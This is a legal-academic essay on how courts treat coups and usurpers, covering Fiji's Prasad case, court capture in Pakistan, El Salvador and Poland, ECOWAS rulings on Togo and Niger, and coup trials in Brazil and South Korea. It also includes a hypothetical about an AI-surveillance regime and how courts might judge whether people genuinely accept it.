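### Fiji's *Prasad* case and what followed

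On 19 May 2000, George Speight and a group of armed men stormed Fiji's parliament and took the prime minister, Mahendra Chaudhry, and much of his cabinet hostage. Ten days later, Commodore Bainimarama, who would also lead the 2006 coup, took power and declared the 1997 constitution abolished. The last hostages were released in July, but the interim civilian government he had installed stayed in office. Chandrika Prasad, a farmer who had been driven from his home, sued in the High Court, which declared that the constitution was still in force.

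The interim government appealed, and its lawyer promised that the government would try to restore constitutional rule if it lost. The appeal judges came from abroad and probably had less to fear from Fiji's army than local judges did. On 1 March 2001, in *Republic of Fiji Islands v Prasad*, Fiji's Court of Appeal ruled that the constitution had never ceased to apply.

They put the burden of proof on the government and set a high standard. It had to show that it was in control, had no rival, and was obeyed out of genuine acceptance. A rival did not need an army, and Chaudhry's coalition qualified because it said it was ready to return to office and still had the support of at least 44 of the 71 members of the House of Representatives. More time in power would make acceptance more likely, and elections would be strong evidence of it.

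The government's evidence came almost entirely from officials. The government pointed out that the administration was working normally, but the judges thought this proved little, because tax and land officials had also kept working throughout the coup. Prasad's lawyers filed five volumes of sworn statements from trade unions, religious bodies and other groups, and showed that emergency regulations banned public protests. The judges concluded that a government which restricted dissent faced "an almost impossible task" in proving that people accepted it.

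The judges also adopted Lord Pearce's rule for the ordinary acts of an unlawful government, so their refusal to recognise the government did not undo the marriages, sales and criminal sentences of the previous nine months.

In *Landmark and Limitations*, Dziedzic (2019) considers that the government largely accepted the decision. It accepted that the constitution was in force, but the elected government never returned to office. The Court of Appeal of Fiji described the next two weeks in *Yabaki v President of the Republic of the Fiji Islands* (2003). Chaudhry wrote to the acting president on the day of the ruling, asking him to summon parliament, and attached a petition from 46 of its 71 elected members. He got no response. On 14 March the president dismissed Chaudhry and made Ratu Tevita Momoedonu caretaker prime minister. Momoedonu advised the president to dissolve the House and resigned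 the next day. The president then reappointed Laisenia Qarase, who had led the interim government, and Qarase won an election that August and September.

Momoedonu had done much the same in May 2000, when he served briefly as acting prime minister, advised the president to suspend parliament and resigned. The constitution let a president dismiss a prime minister only if his government had failed to win, or had lost, the confidence of the House. The House had not met to vote. In July 2001 a High Court judge held that the president should have recalled parliament, but upheld the other steps as constitutional or, failing that, as necessary.

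*Prasad* led to an election under the old constitution within six months, but the men who had lost the case kept control of the government while the country prepared to vote.

| Case | Did the usurper or his appointees still govern? | What the court asked | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Dosso*, Pakistan, 1958 | Yes | Had the coup succeeded? | Lawful |
| *Matovu*, Uganda, 1966 | Yes | Was the new constitution effective? | Lawful |
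| *Madzimbamuto*, Privy Council, 1968 | Yes, but the judges sat in London | Was the lawful government still trying to regain control? | Unlawful |
| *Ndhlovu*, Rhodesia, 1968 | Yes | Was the government likely to stay in control? | Lawful |
| *Asma Jilani*, Pakistan, 1972 | No | Had people come to obey by habit? | Unlawful |
| *Mitchell*, Grenada, mid-1980s | No | Did people obey willingly? | Not recognised |
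| *Mokotso*, Lesotho, 1988 | Yes | Did people obey, even unwillingly? | Lawful |
| *Prasad*, Fiji, 2001 | Yes | Did people obey willingly? | Unlawful |

In these cases, whether the usurper could still punish the judges predicts the result about as well as the legal test does. The exception is *Prasad*, where the government had asked for the ruling and promised to respect it.

### Validate, refuse, resign or decline to answer

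Mahmud identifies four things a judge can do after a successful coup: validate the new government, apply the old constitution strictly, resign, or declare the question political and leave it to others.

He argues that courts should not validate coups, because whether a government deserves to rule is a moral and political question. He thinks whether its orders count as law is a separate question for legal theorists, which no judge needs to settle. In his view, the courts that followed Kelsen confused the two questions, and so morally endorsed the coups while claiming only to report a fact. He also finds their evidence remarkably thin, since they relied mainly on statements from officials the usurper controlled and on facts they considered too well known to need proof.

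His criticism is persuasive, and Fiji's use of Lord Pearce's rule strengthens it. If a court can protect ordinary people's marriages and contracts without recognising the usurper, recognition mostly benefits the usurper.

A court's refusal to recognise a usurper can work if he still wants to appear lawful, as in *Prasad*. But Fiji's next coup government abolished the constitution within a day of losing in court in 2009. Fieldsend thought judges should refuse recognition even when they expect to fail, because a court deterred by fear of failure has accepted the illegality.

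A judge who resigns keeps a clear conscience and may embarrass the new rulers, but also gives them a vacancy to fill. Fieldsend's resignation did not stop Rhodesia's courts from recognising the government a few months later. If a whole court resigned together, the new rulers would have more trouble finding replacements, and officials would be more likely to notice.

Mahmud prefers to treat the question as political. The leading example is *Luther v. Borden*, which the US Supreme Court decided in 1849. Rhode Island still used a colonial charter that let few men without property vote. In 1842 reformers led by Thomas Dorr adopted their own constitution and elected a rival government. The charter government declared martial law, and Luther Borden, one of its militiamen, broke into the house of Martin Luther, a Dorr supporter. Martin Luther sued for trespass, arguing that the government Borden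 acted for no longer had any authority. Chief Justice Taney held that Congress and the president had the power to decide which government was lawful, and the courts did not.

The ruling was less neutral than it sounds, because Borden won. If nobody may question a government's right to rule, the people who carry out its orders are legally protected. In Uganda, Obote's lawyers wanted the judges to call the question political.

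Taney could also leave it to other institutions to decide which government was lawful. President John Tyler had already sided with the charter government, and Congress was free to disagree with him. After a coup that closes parliament, the usurper may be the only political branch left. Declining to rule may still be the best choice for judges who would otherwise validate the coup or lose their court. But Mahmud's case for declining as a general rule is weaker than his case against validation.

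### Constitutional bans and swearing-in ceremonies

Some constitutions try to prevent judges from validating coups. Article 6 of Pakistan's constitution makes it high treason to overthrow or suspend the constitution by force or other unconstitutional means. In 2010 parliament added clause 2A, which bars any court, including the Supreme Court, from validating such an act. Article 46 of Peru's constitution declares that nobody owes obedience to a usurping government and that its acts are void.

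A usurper can announce that the ban on validating coups lapsed with the rest of the constitution, and a judge who follows *Dosso* would have to agree. Pakistan has not had an open military coup since it adopted the ban in 2010, so nobody knows how its judges would respond. The ban might still help a judge who wants to refuse validation, because he can say the decision isn't his to make. It also gives him reason to fear that a later government may hold him to account if he validates the coup.

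A ban on courts validating coups might not cover a court that only swears in the usurper. On 30 August 2023, officers in Gabon overthrew President Ali Bongo just after the electoral authority had declared him re-elected. They said they were dissolving the country's institutions, including the Constitutional Court. Five days later their leader, General Brice Oligui Nguema, took the presidential oath before that court's judges. In April 2025 he won a presidential election with more than 90% of the vote, by the official count.

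Madagascar's High Constitutional Court endorsed a military takeover on the day it happened. On 14 October 2025, after weeks of protests, legislators voted to remove President Andry Rajoelina, who had left the country. Colonel Michael Randrianirina announced that the army was taking over and that he was suspending several institutions, including the court. The same day, the court invited him to act as head of state and called for elections within 60 days. He took the oath before its judges on 17 October but planned to stay in power for up to two years. The court had also endorsed Rajoelina after an army-backed takeover in 2009.

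Neither court seriously tested whether people accepted the new ruler, although crowds celebrated both takeovers. The soldiers evidently valued a judge's approval, even from a court they had just claimed to dissolve or suspend, so the judges could have asked for more in return, such as a binding election date before the ceremony.

### A regime that rules by AI surveillance

Suppose a general seizes power and uses AI to read messages, track faces in the street and identify people who might organise opposition. Police visit those people before they act. Everyone else pays taxes and goes to work, and a year passes without a protest.

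This regime would pass the *Dosso* test within weeks, because people would obey it. It would also pass Cullinan's test, since he accepted unwilling obedience. It might have some difficulty with Lord Reid's question about a rival, but surveillance would soon leave no rivals except exiles. Only a requirement that people obey willingly could keep a court from recognising it.

Courts have usually treated time as evidence of acceptance, because people who resent a government tend to show it sooner or later. Suppose, as an invented example, that a resented government has a 30% chance of serious unrest each year and an accepted one has a 5% chance. The chance of ten quiet years in a row is

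0.70^10 ≈ 0.03 under a resented government

0.95^10 ≈ 0.60 under an accepted one

so ten quiet years are about 21 times as likely if people accept the government. If AI surveillance cuts the risk of unrest under the resented government to 5%, ten quiet years are equally likely in both cases and tell the court nothing.

An election would be better evidence, but only if voters trust that the ballot is secret. They might reasonably fear that a system with data on their friends, purchases and reading habits can be used to guess how they voted.

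Survey researchers can ask dangerous questions using a list experiment. They show one random group three harmless statements and a second group the same three plus "I accept this government". Each person reports only how many statements they agree with. If the averages are 1.8 and 2.2, about 40% of people accept the government, yet no individual has revealed an opinion. With 1,000 people in each group and answers that typically vary by about one statement, the margin of error is roughly nine percentage points. But a regime that can predict someone's answers to the harmless statements can often work out their answer to the remaining one. Even if it can't, people who believe it can will answer as if the regime could see their opinion.

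A court might do better to leave the burden of proof with the regime, as Fiji's judges did. A ban on protests made it almost impossible for that government to prove that the public accepted it, and pervasive surveillance should count against a regime in the same way. The regime also has the best data in the country on what people think. A court could order it to let independent experts examine its loyalty scores and threat reports, and treat a refusal as evidence that the records show widespread dissent. The regime might falsify these records, but it would still have to keep an accurate set to decide whom to arrest.

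This approach could lead a court to reject a government that most people support. That mistake does fairly little harm if the court upholds ordinary transactions under Lord Pearce's rule. The government can also correct the mistake by switching off the surveillance and holding a credible vote.

The acceptance test has a gap, however, because it excludes only obedience that comes from fear. A regime could use AI to control what people read and tailor its arguments to each person until most people sincerely approve of it. Haynes's fourth condition, that the government must not appear oppressive and undemocratic, might rule out such a regime. But Fiji's judges suggested that this condition went too far and left it out of their test.

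## Captured courts and the reach of regional courts

Judges can apply tests like these only if they are free to rule against the government. In 2009 Fiji's president dismissed every judge, but many rulers prefer to capture a court by changing its members or powers so that it serves them. A captured court can still issue rulings the ruler wants, such as one allowing a president to run again. People who lose there may still be able to sue in a regional court, which is harder for the ruler to capture, although its rulings are easier to ignore.

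### Four ways to capture a court

General Pervez Musharraf purged Pakistan's courts by requiring judges to swear an oath. A ruler who uses this method doesn't have to accuse anyone, because a judge who doesn't swear by the deadline loses office. Musharraf used the first oath, in January 2000, to remove six of the Supreme Court's thirteen judges before the court ruled on his coup.

Musharraf again demanded an oath from judges on 3 November 2007, while the Supreme Court was considering whether he could be president and army chief at once. Seven judges led by Chief Justice Iftikhar Chaudhry issued an order the same day, telling other judges not to take the oath and officials not to obey. Soldiers confined Chaudhry to his house. About 60 senior judges across the country refused the oath or never got the chance to take it, and within three weeks the reshaped Supreme Court had dismissed the challenges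 to Musharraf's election. But the oath also made it public which judges had refused. Lawyers marched for them, and Chaudhry returned to office in March 2009, after Musharraf had resigned.

On 1 May 2021, the day El Salvador's new Legislative Assembly first met, President Nayib Bukele's party and its allies removed all five judges of the constitutional chamber and the attorney general. The constitution allows a two-thirds majority to remove judges for reasons specified by law, and 64 of the 84 members voted for the removals. They objected mainly to the chamber's pandemic rulings. The judges declared their dismissal unconstitutional, but police escorted their replacements into the court building that night.

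Four months later the new judges ruled that Bukele could run for a second consecutive term, although most lawyers had thought the constitution prohibited it. He won in February 2024. On 31 July 2025 the Assembly voted 57 to 3 to abolish presidential term limits and lengthen the term from five years to six. Bukele therefore needed the captured court mainly for one election, after which his party could change the constitution.

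Poland's Law and Justice party (PiS) captured the Constitutional Tribunal through appointments. The Sejm, the lower house of parliament, elects the Tribunal's 15 judges for single nine-year terms. In October 2015 the outgoing Sejm elected five judges, two of them to seats that would become vacant only after its term ended. President Andrzej Duda refused to swear in any of the five, and the new PiS majority elected five of its own. The Tribunal held that three of the original elections were valid, so three of the PiS judges had no vacant seats to fill. Those three eventually joined the Tribunal anyway, and PiS appointees became a majority as other seats opened up.

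Three irregular judges out of 15 can taint most of a court's work. If the Tribunal drew panels of five at random, the chance that a panel included at least one of the three would be

1 − C(12, 5) / C(15, 5) = 1 − 792 / 3003 ≈ 0.74

or about three panels in four. This matters because in 2021 the European Court of Human Rights ruled that a case heard by one of these judges had not come before a court established by law. The EU's Court of Justice went further in December 2025 and found that the Tribunal as a whole was not independent and impartial, according to Hindustan Times' *Poland’s president won’t swear in judges and its government won’t publish rulings*.

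A government can also leave the judges in place and move the important cases elsewhere. In November 2025, Pakistan's parliament passed the 27th Amendment, which moved constitutional cases from the Supreme Court to a new Federal Constitutional Court. The president appointed the new court's first judges on the prime minister's advice. Two Supreme Court judges, Mansoor Ali Shah and Athar Minallah, resigned in protest.

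The same amendment gave the army chief, Field Marshal Asim Munir, a new post at the head of all the armed forces and lifelong immunity from criminal prosecution. Munir received the immunity while still in command and without having to give anything up, which weakens the argument that a powerful man will retire more readily if he needn't fear prison. Parliament passed the amendment with the two-thirds majorities that the constitution requires, so it is harder to challenge in law than Musharraf's oaths were, and any challenger must also persuade the court that the amendment created.

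### Poland's attempt to undo the capture

PiS lost power in 2023 to a coalition led by Donald Tusk. His government stopped publishing the Tribunal's rulings, which keeps them from taking effect, although the constitution requires their immediate publication. It also tried to pass new laws on the judiciary, but Duda and his successor, Karol Nawrocki, vetoed them. Overriding a veto takes 276 votes if all 460 members of the Sejm attend, but the coalition won only 243 in a confidence vote in June 2025.

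In 2026 the coalition began filling the Tribunal's empty seats. By law, a new judge takes office after swearing an oath in the president's presence. President Nawrocki, a PiS ally, refused to swear in five of the eight new judges, citing concerns about their qualifications or how parliament had chosen them. The five took the oath in parliament instead, but the Tribunal's president, Bogdan Święczkowski, a former deputy justice minister under PiS, kept them out of the building.

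At about 6 p.m. on 30 October 2026, the Tribunal's website announced that Święczkowski and his deputy, Bartłomiej Sochański, were suspended for a month. Anna Korwin-Piotrowska, one of the five judges without a presidential oath, had signed the orders and said she was now in charge. Riot police surrounded the building (NDTV, *In Poland, Judge Suspends Her Court's President. Protests, Coup Claim Follow*, 2026). Miller's *Polish president calls emergency talks* (2026) reports that Nawrocki turned back from a flight to Senegal and, during the night, pushed past judges standing in the court's doorway. The old leadership still controlled the Tribunal's X account and used it to accuse everyone involved of staging a coup.

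Whether Korwin-Piotrowska was a judge depends on the oath. Her side holds that the Sejm's vote alone makes someone a judge. Jaraczewski (2026), in *The Oath “Towards” the President and the Suspension of the Chief Justice*, calls the oath "largely ceremonial", though he also describes it as the act that completes the election. The Venice Commission, which advises the Council of Europe on constitutional law, said in October that Nawrocki should swear the judges in. But Poland's Constitutional Tribunal has ruled that letting new judges swear before a notary would contradict the president's role in their appointment. Tusk's government doesn't accept the Tribunal's rulings, so the ruling did not settle the dispute.

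Even if she was a judge, she may have had no power to suspend her court's president. She relied on a law that allows the immediate suspension of judges in the ordinary courts, and argued that other statutes extend it to the Tribunal. She invoked a separate rule to act in the president's place, which passes his duties to the judge with the longest legal career if he can't perform them. The constitutional lawyer Mateusz Radajewski objects in *Co jeśli inny sędzia zarządzi przerwę w czynnościach Anny Korwin-Piotrowskiej?* (Rzeczpospolita, 2026) that only the justice minister may suspend a court's president under the suspension law. Legislators excluded fellow judges because they might benefit from the vacancy. Since the minister has no authority over the Tribunal, Radajewski concludes that nobody can use the law against its president.

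Other lawyers disagreed with her and with each other. In a second Rzeczpospolita article, *„Prawo nie zna takiej konstrukcji”* (2026), Jacek Zaleśny of the University of Warsaw said that only the general assembly of the Tribunal's judges can suspend its president. Jerzy Stępień, a former president of the Tribunal, saw a possible basis for the order but wanted to study it further. Marcin Matczak, a law professor who had opposed the PiS reforms, thought it had no legal basis.

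Korwin-Piotrowska's best reply is that Święczkowski had disabled the normal remedy. He had kept elected judges out of the general assembly, so it could hardly act against him. She also blamed him for the assembly's failure to adopt a budget for 2027, which she said could stop the Tribunal from functioning. Her reply is close to an argument from state necessity, and it is stronger than Zia's because she had not caused the deadlock. Scheppele, Pech and Kisilowski go further in *Whose Coup?* (2026), arguing that the two suspended men had usurped the leadership of an unlawfully composed court, so removing them was a necessary step towards restoring the rule of law.

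The government's argument about the oath is more convincing than its argument about the suspension. If Nawrocki could block a judge by not attending a ceremony, he would have a veto over appointments that the constitution gives to the Sejm. But Radajewski's objection would still apply even if Nawrocki had sworn in all eight judges.

On 26 November the Tribunal's disciplinary court upheld the order and suspended Święczkowski for 12 months. According to OKO.press' *TK zawiesił prezesa Święczkowskiego na 12 miesięcy* (2026), this was the first ruling on whether the October order was legal. Two of the panel's three members, Krystian Markiewicz and Maciej Taborowski, were among the judges Święczkowski had excluded. RMF24's *Jest decyzja ws. Święczkowskiego. Sąd dyscyplinarny TK poinformował* reports that Maciej Berek, whom he had also excluded, rejected his lawyers' request for the panel to step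 aside. The PiS-era judges also had an interest in the outcome, so the Tribunal may not have had three members both sides would have trusted.

Święczkowski calls the judges now running the Tribunal "robed usurpers" and denies that he is suspended, according to Notes from Poland's *Disputed Polish constitutional court announces 12-month suspension of chief justice* (2026). He has said that the lawful judges will work "in exile" from another office. The week before the ruling, an assembly called by Korwin-Piotrowska voted to let prosecutors charge him in four matters but refused to let them arrest him (RMF24's *Święczkowski*). She has announced another assembly for 17 December on his immunity. Sochański replied that he had called no such meeting, according to the conservative website Fronda's *Korwin-Piotrowska twierdzi, że zwołała ZO. Mocna riposta!* (2026). In early December, Euronews' *Πολωνικό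 Συνταγματικό Δικαστήριο* (2026) reported a plan to reform the Tribunal and clear 1,200 cases. Two people thus claim to lead Poland's constitutional court, and parliamentary elections are due in 2027.

Asking whether the government has used force against the body reviewing it is a test that works for most self-coups, but not here. If Korwin-Piotrowska was lawfully in charge, the police were protecting the court at the request of its head, but if she wasn't, they were helping the government take it over. An outsider has to decide who the judges are before deciding who attacked them, which is difficult when a court has been captured because the people best placed to answer are parties to the dispute.

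Both sides have now used some of the same methods. Duda refused to swear in elected judges in 2015, as did Nawrocki in 2026. PiS governments also left unfavourable rulings unpublished. A future PiS government could cite the October suspension as a precedent. But waiting for the old judges' terms to end would not have solved the problem while the president refused to swear in their successors.

Courts outside Poland have influenced the dispute from the start. Tusk's government cites the European judgments to justify not publishing the Tribunal's rulings. In November the European Court of Human Rights resumed proceedings in more than 1,600 cases about alleged irregularities in Polish courts under PiS, according to Infobae's *Crisis política en Polonia* (2026). Super Express' *Bogdan Święczkowski zawieszony na rok. Co dalej z Trybunałem Konstytucyjnym?* (2026) notes that Święczkowski, who used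 to criticise European institutions and their rulings, has turned to the same court over his suspension.

### Togo and the African rule against entrenchment

The African Charter on Democracy, Elections and Governance, an African Union treaty in force since 2012, treats some kinds of entrenchment as seriously as a coup. Article 23 lists five "unconstitutional changes of government". Three involve force: a coup against an elected government, an intervention by mercenaries and a takeover by rebels. The fourth is an incumbent's refusal to hand over power after losing a free and fair election. The fifth, in Article 23(5), is any change to the constitution or laws that infringes the principles of democratic change of government, so a parliament can violate the Charter by passing a law or amendment.

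West Africans can bring such claims to the court of ECOWAS, the Economic Community of West African States, without first going through their own country's courts. This is a great advantage if the government has captured those courts.

In Togo, Faure Gnassingbé had been president since 2005, when he succeeded his father, and term limits would eventually have forced him out. On 25 March 2024, the National Assembly adopted a constitution that ended direct presidential elections and moved most executive power to a new post, president of the Council of Ministers. The Togolese League of Human Rights and twelve other applicants, including opposition parties, sued in April 2024. Gnassingbé took the new post in May 2025.

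The ECOWAS Court ruled on 29 January 2026 that the reform was an unconstitutional change of government under Article 23(5), as Benin Web TV's *Togo* (2026) reports. The judgment became widely known only in June. The judges relied on the reform's timing, content and expected effect. The Assembly's mandate had expired on 31 December 2023, it had not consulted the country, and legislative elections were close. The judges concluded that the reform aimed to get around presidential term limits.

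The Court rejected the applicants' other main claim, that the reform had violated citizens' right to take part in public affairs. Legislative elections had gone ahead, and nobody had shown that the government had stopped people from voting or standing. The judges told Togo to make sure that any future reform complied with its international obligations, but they did not annul the new constitution, impose a sanction or order Gnassingbé to leave office.

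The judgment binds Togo, because the ECOWAS treaty makes the Court's judgments binding on member states. Africanews is therefore wrong to call it "not legally binding", while a Radio France Internationale report carried by allAfrica (2026) describes the Court as ordering Togo to act. But the order applies only to reforms that Togo has not yet proposed. Togo can therefore obey it and still keep its 2024 constitution and its leader, even though the Court found that both came from a breach of the Charter. Benin Web TV is more accurate than Africanews, reporting that the judgment has no immediate binding effect on the contested reform.

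Togo's government had not publicly responded by late June, and it did not answer Radio France Internationale's questions. Opposition groups demanded a transition to a new constitutional order, and one of their leaders, Jean Kissi, urged Togolese at home and abroad to mobilise for it.

Regional judges have some reason to avoid giving orders that a government will defy. In November 2020 the African Court on Human and Peoples' Rights ordered Benin to repeal a constitutional revision. Benin had already decided to stop its citizens from suing it directly in that court, and it held its next presidential election under the revised text anyway. The Togo judgment gave the government no specific order to defy, which also leaves the opposition with none that it could ask other states to enforce.

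### Niger's deposed president

The same court had been much bolder about Niger. Soldiers overthrew President Mohamed Bazoum on 26 July 2023 and locked him up with his wife and son. On 15 December the ECOWAS Court ruled that their detention was arbitrary and ordered their immediate release. It also held that Bazoum was still the lawful president and ordered Niger to restore him to office. The junta let his son go in January 2024, after mediation by Togo, but was still holding Bazoum two years after the judgment.

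A week before that judgment, the Court had rejected the junta's request to suspend ECOWAS sanctions. It held that soldiers who had taken power unconstitutionally could not sue in Niger's name. Nobody had to enforce this ruling, because it only refused a request.

ECOWAS could in principle have sent troops as enforcers. In January 2017, Adama Barrow was sworn in as the Gambia's president in Senegal because Yahya Jammeh, whom he had defeated in the election, refused to leave office. About 7,000 ECOWAS troops entered the Gambia within hours, and Jammeh went into exile. After Niger's coup, ECOWAS threatened to use force if the coup leaders did not restore President Bazoum within a week, but it never invaded.

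*More Stick and Less Carrot* (Niyo, 2025) explains why an invasion would have been legally doubtful. The UN Charter forbids states even to threaten force against each other, except in self-defence or with the Security Council's authorisation. A government may also invite foreign troops in. Bazoum appealed for help, but on the traditional view only a government in effective control of the country can invite them. Recent African practice gives more weight to whether the government was elected, and the Security Council called Bazoum's government legitimate two days after the coup.

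The dispute resembles the one over revolutionary legality because it is about whether a president keeps his legal powers after losing control of the state. A court ruling that he is still president strengthens the case that he can ask for foreign troops. In Niger, the judgment came more than four months after the ultimatum, when few governments still wanted to fight.

Niger had also ratified a 1999 ECOWAS protocol that allows military intervention after an unconstitutional change of government. The soldiers could claim to have withdrawn Niger's consent. Niyo suggests limiting a new regime's power to withdraw consent, at least for a time, because the protocol exists to protect states from people who seize power unconstitutionally.

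In January 2024 Niger, Mali and Burkina Faso, all under military rule, announced that they were leaving ECOWAS, and their exit took effect a year later. They accused the bloc of imposing inhumane sanctions and serving foreign powers. Leaving doesn't cancel a judgment from 2023, but it removes the Court's authority over what the three governments do afterwards. A regional court therefore has power over a usurper only as long as he thinks membership is worth keeping, unless enough other members are willing to send troops.

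The African Union's Malabo Protocol of 2014 would let an African court try individuals for unconstitutional changes of government, including manipulating a constitution, but too few states have ratified it for it to take effect. Niyo points out that it would also give sitting heads of state and senior officials immunity, which would protect a usurper while he held power.

### Who cares about a judgment without enforcers

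A foreign government can cite a regional court's judgment as a reason to refuse to recognize a usurper. Its banks then have to decide who may withdraw the deposits of the state he seized, and its aid agency has to decide who may sign for a grant. Officials in those institutions could lose their jobs or be sued if they pay the wrong person, which gives them reasons to obey the law even if the usurper threatens them. A judgment also makes it harder for him to claim abroad that he rules lawfully, whatever his own judges have said.

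Niger shows that isolation can be costly for a state and still achieve little. Foreign aid had paid for roughly 40% of the budget. After the coup, ECOWAS closed its members' borders with Niger, the regional central bank froze the state's assets, and Nigeria cut off electricity. The junta had to cut planned spending and missed debt payments. But it kept power, found a new military partner in Russia, and presented the sanctions as an attack on ordinary Nigeriens. ECOWAS lifted most of them in February 2024, citing humanitarian reasons, while Bazoum was still in detention. The pressure came mainly from political decisions made in the first days after the coup, months before the Court ruled, so the judgment probably contributed little to it.

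Outside bodies also tend to forgive a usurper who holds an election. The African Charter bars people who carry out an unconstitutional change of government from standing in the election meant to restore democracy. The African Union nonetheless lifted Gabon's suspension in April 2025, the month its coup leader won the presidential election. Outside bodies usually react even less when leaders entrench themselves by vote. The Inter-American Court of Human Rights advised in 2021 that indefinite presidential re-election is incompatible with the region's human rights treaty, but El Salvador adopted indefinite re-election four years later.

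A usurper who relies on AI might be more vulnerable than Niger's generals if he has to import chips or rent data centres and models from foreign companies. The companies' governments could forbid the sales, and the companies' lawyers might advise stopping before then if a court had ruled that he did not represent the state. He could look for another supplier, as Niger did for weapons. But the countries that build the most advanced AI need much less from foreign suppliers and lenders, and the United States and China are not subject to any regional court that could order a deposed government's return.

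## Trials and annulments after a usurper loses power

A usurper who can ignore a regional court may still face his own country's courts once he loses power. But leaders who succeeded in seizing power have usually been tried much later than those who failed, and a usurper who expects to rule for life has little reason to fear a trial.

### Failed attempts in Brazil and South Korea

Jair Bolsonaro lost Brazil's presidential election to Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva in October 2022. Prosecutors said he then discussed a decree to overturn the result with the heads of the armed forces, and that the plot included plans to kill Lula. The army and air force commanders testified that they had refused to take part. On 11 September 2025 a panel of Brazil's Supreme Court convicted Bolsonaro by four votes to one and sentenced him to 27 years and three months. By December 2026 he was imprisoned at home because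 of poor health, according to ABC News' *Brazil Supreme Court reviews law that would reduce ex-president Bolsonaro's sentence* (2026).

Bolsonaro never closed Congress or sent soldiers into it, but Brazilian law makes it a crime even to attempt a coup. This is sensible because prosecutors could hardly charge someone whose coup had succeeded. The dissenting judge, Luiz Fux, thought Bolsonaro had at most considered or prepared a coup, and the law punishes neither.

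Brazil's Congress has since tried to shorten the sentences. In April 2026 it overrode Lula's veto of Law 15,402 (The Rio Times, *Brazil Court Tests Law Cutting Coup Terms*, 2026). Judges may no longer add the penalties for attempting a coup and for attempting to abolish democratic rule if both happened in the same context. People who joined a crowd without leading or financing it also get shorter terms. Bolsonaro's sentence could fall to about 20 years, according to O Liberal's *No STF, Toffoli acompanha Moraes para validar a Lei da Dosimetria*.

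The Supreme Court suspended the law and began voting on it on 4 December 2026. Alexandre de Moraes, the judge in charge of the coup cases, voted to uphold it. He reasoned that abolishing a crime would have been an unconstitutional amnesty, but the law abolished none (O Liberal's *Moraes a favor da Lei da Dosimetria*).

Yoon Suk Yeol's six hours of martial law have led to even heavier sentences in South Korea. On 9 July 2026, the Supreme Court upheld Yoon's seven-year term for bypassing his Cabinet, falsifying and destroying the martial law proclamation, and using his guards to resist arrest (Los Angeles Times, *South Korea’s Supreme Court upholds prison sentence for Yoon*).

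In December, Yoon was still appealing two longer sentences. One is life imprisonment, which a trial court imposed in February for leading an insurrection. Prosecutors have asked the appeals court for death, the only other penalty the law allows for a ringleader (Xinhua's *S. Korea's special counsel seeks death penalty for ex-President Yoon* (2026)), and the court plans to rule on 26 January 2027. The other is 30 years for ordering drone flights over North Korea in October 2024 to create a pretext for martial law. His lawyers say the flights were a response to the North's launches of balloons carrying trash.

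By early December 2026 prosecutors had charged 75 people, 56 of them with insurrection, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Two years after martial law, 75 have been indicted*. Five senior commanders received prison sentences of 9 to 18 years, and trial courts acquitted 15 defendants.

On 19 November, the Supreme Court made insurrection convictions harder to obtain when it ruled in the case of former prime minister Han Duck-soo. It held that insurrection requires wanting to undermine the constitutional order, or at least being willing to accept that result, and that knowing it might happen is not enough. The judges doubted that Han had this intent when he proposed a Cabinet meeting before the declaration. But they upheld other findings against him, including that he had examined plans to cut off electricity and water to media outlets (News' *South Korea’s top court overturns ex-Premier Han’s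 15-year prison sentence* (2026)).

The new standard may help Colonel Cho Sung-hyun, who testified that he had kept his reinforcements on the far side of a bridge. Prosecutors have charged him with insurrection anyway, along with the former deputy intelligence chief who said he had refused to help track down politicians. Their trials have barely begun. Convicting officers who stopped partway through carrying out their orders may give the next officer less reason to stop, but acquitting everyone who claims to have been reluctant makes it safer to obey such orders.

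In November 2025, a Peruvian court sentenced Pedro Castillo to more than eleven years in prison for conspiracy. It did not convict him of rebellion, because nobody had taken up arms for him.

### Chun Doo-hwan and the successful coup

South Korean courts had already convicted a usurper who had succeeded in taking power. On 12 December 1979, weeks after President Park Chung-hee was assassinated, General Chun Doo-hwan took control of the army with the help of General Roh Tae-woo. In May 1980 he extended martial law to the whole country, and his troops crushed an uprising in the city of Gwangju, killing an estimated 300 or more civilians. Chun was president until 1988, and Roh until 1993.

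Their successor, Kim Young-sam, had been a dissident, but he won office as the leader of a party formed by merging his own with Roh's. He wanted to leave the generals to the judgment of history. In October 1994 prosecutors concluded that the events of December 1979 were a mutiny but charged nobody.

In July 1995, after questioning 269 people about the events of May 1980, South Korean prosecutors announced that they had "no authority to prosecute the leaders of a successful coup". Waters calls this conclusion laughable in *Korean Constitutionalism and the 'Special Act' to Prosecute Former Presidents*. But the judges in Pakistan's *Dosso* case had reasoned in much the same way, as Mahmud recounts.

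About 300 citizens asked the Constitutional Court to overturn the prosecutors' decision. Then, in October 1995, an opposition legislator revealed that Roh had kept a secret fund, and Roh admitted collecting 500 billion won, or about $650 million. The scandal made Kim's ties to Roh a liability, and on 24 November he ordered his party to write a law allowing prosecutors to charge the generals.

Newspapers soon reported that the Constitutional Court was about to rule that successful coups are subject to the law. But the judges would also have found that the time limit for charging the generals with treason had expired. The citizens withdrew their petition before the court could announce its ruling.

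The time limit for prosecution was 15 years. South Korea's constitution allowed prosecutors to charge a sitting president with treason, so legally the clock had kept running while Chun and Roh were in office, even though no prosecutor could have charged them in practice. On 19 December 1995 the National Assembly voted 225 to 20 to exclude the time up to the end of Roh's presidency from the 15 years. It also abolished the time limit for such crimes in future.

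Several of Chun's associates argued that the law punished them retroactively. On 16 February 1996, five of the nine constitutional justices agreed that it was unconstitutional if the limitation period had already expired. Striking down a law takes six votes, so the law stood.

Waters worries that the Assembly set a bad precedent by bypassing the constitution to prosecute two men the public despised. But time limits make sense only if prosecutors had a chance to act, and Chun had made sure they didn't. Without an exception, a usurper could gain immunity by ruling for 15 years. Abolishing the limit in advance, as the Assembly also did, avoids most of the problem Waters raises.

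The prosecutors' second argument didn't depend on the new law. They claimed that the insurrection had lasted until martial law ended on 24 January 1981. They filed the treason charges on 23 January 1996, one day before 15 years had passed.

In August 1996 a Seoul court sentenced Chun to death and Roh to 22 and a half years. An appeals court reduced these to life and about 17 years. On 17 April 1997 the Supreme Court of Korea upheld the convictions for mutiny and treason in *Supreme Court Decision 96Do3376*. The majority rejected the claim that Chun's coup had created a new legal order once voters approved his constitution in a referendum. One justice dissented, arguing that judges should not review a change of regime on that scale. The court also held that a usurper who stops state institutions from working for some time has disabled them in the legal sense, even if he never abolishes them.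 This reading makes it easier to prosecute a leader like Yoon, who tried to block parliament but did not abolish it.

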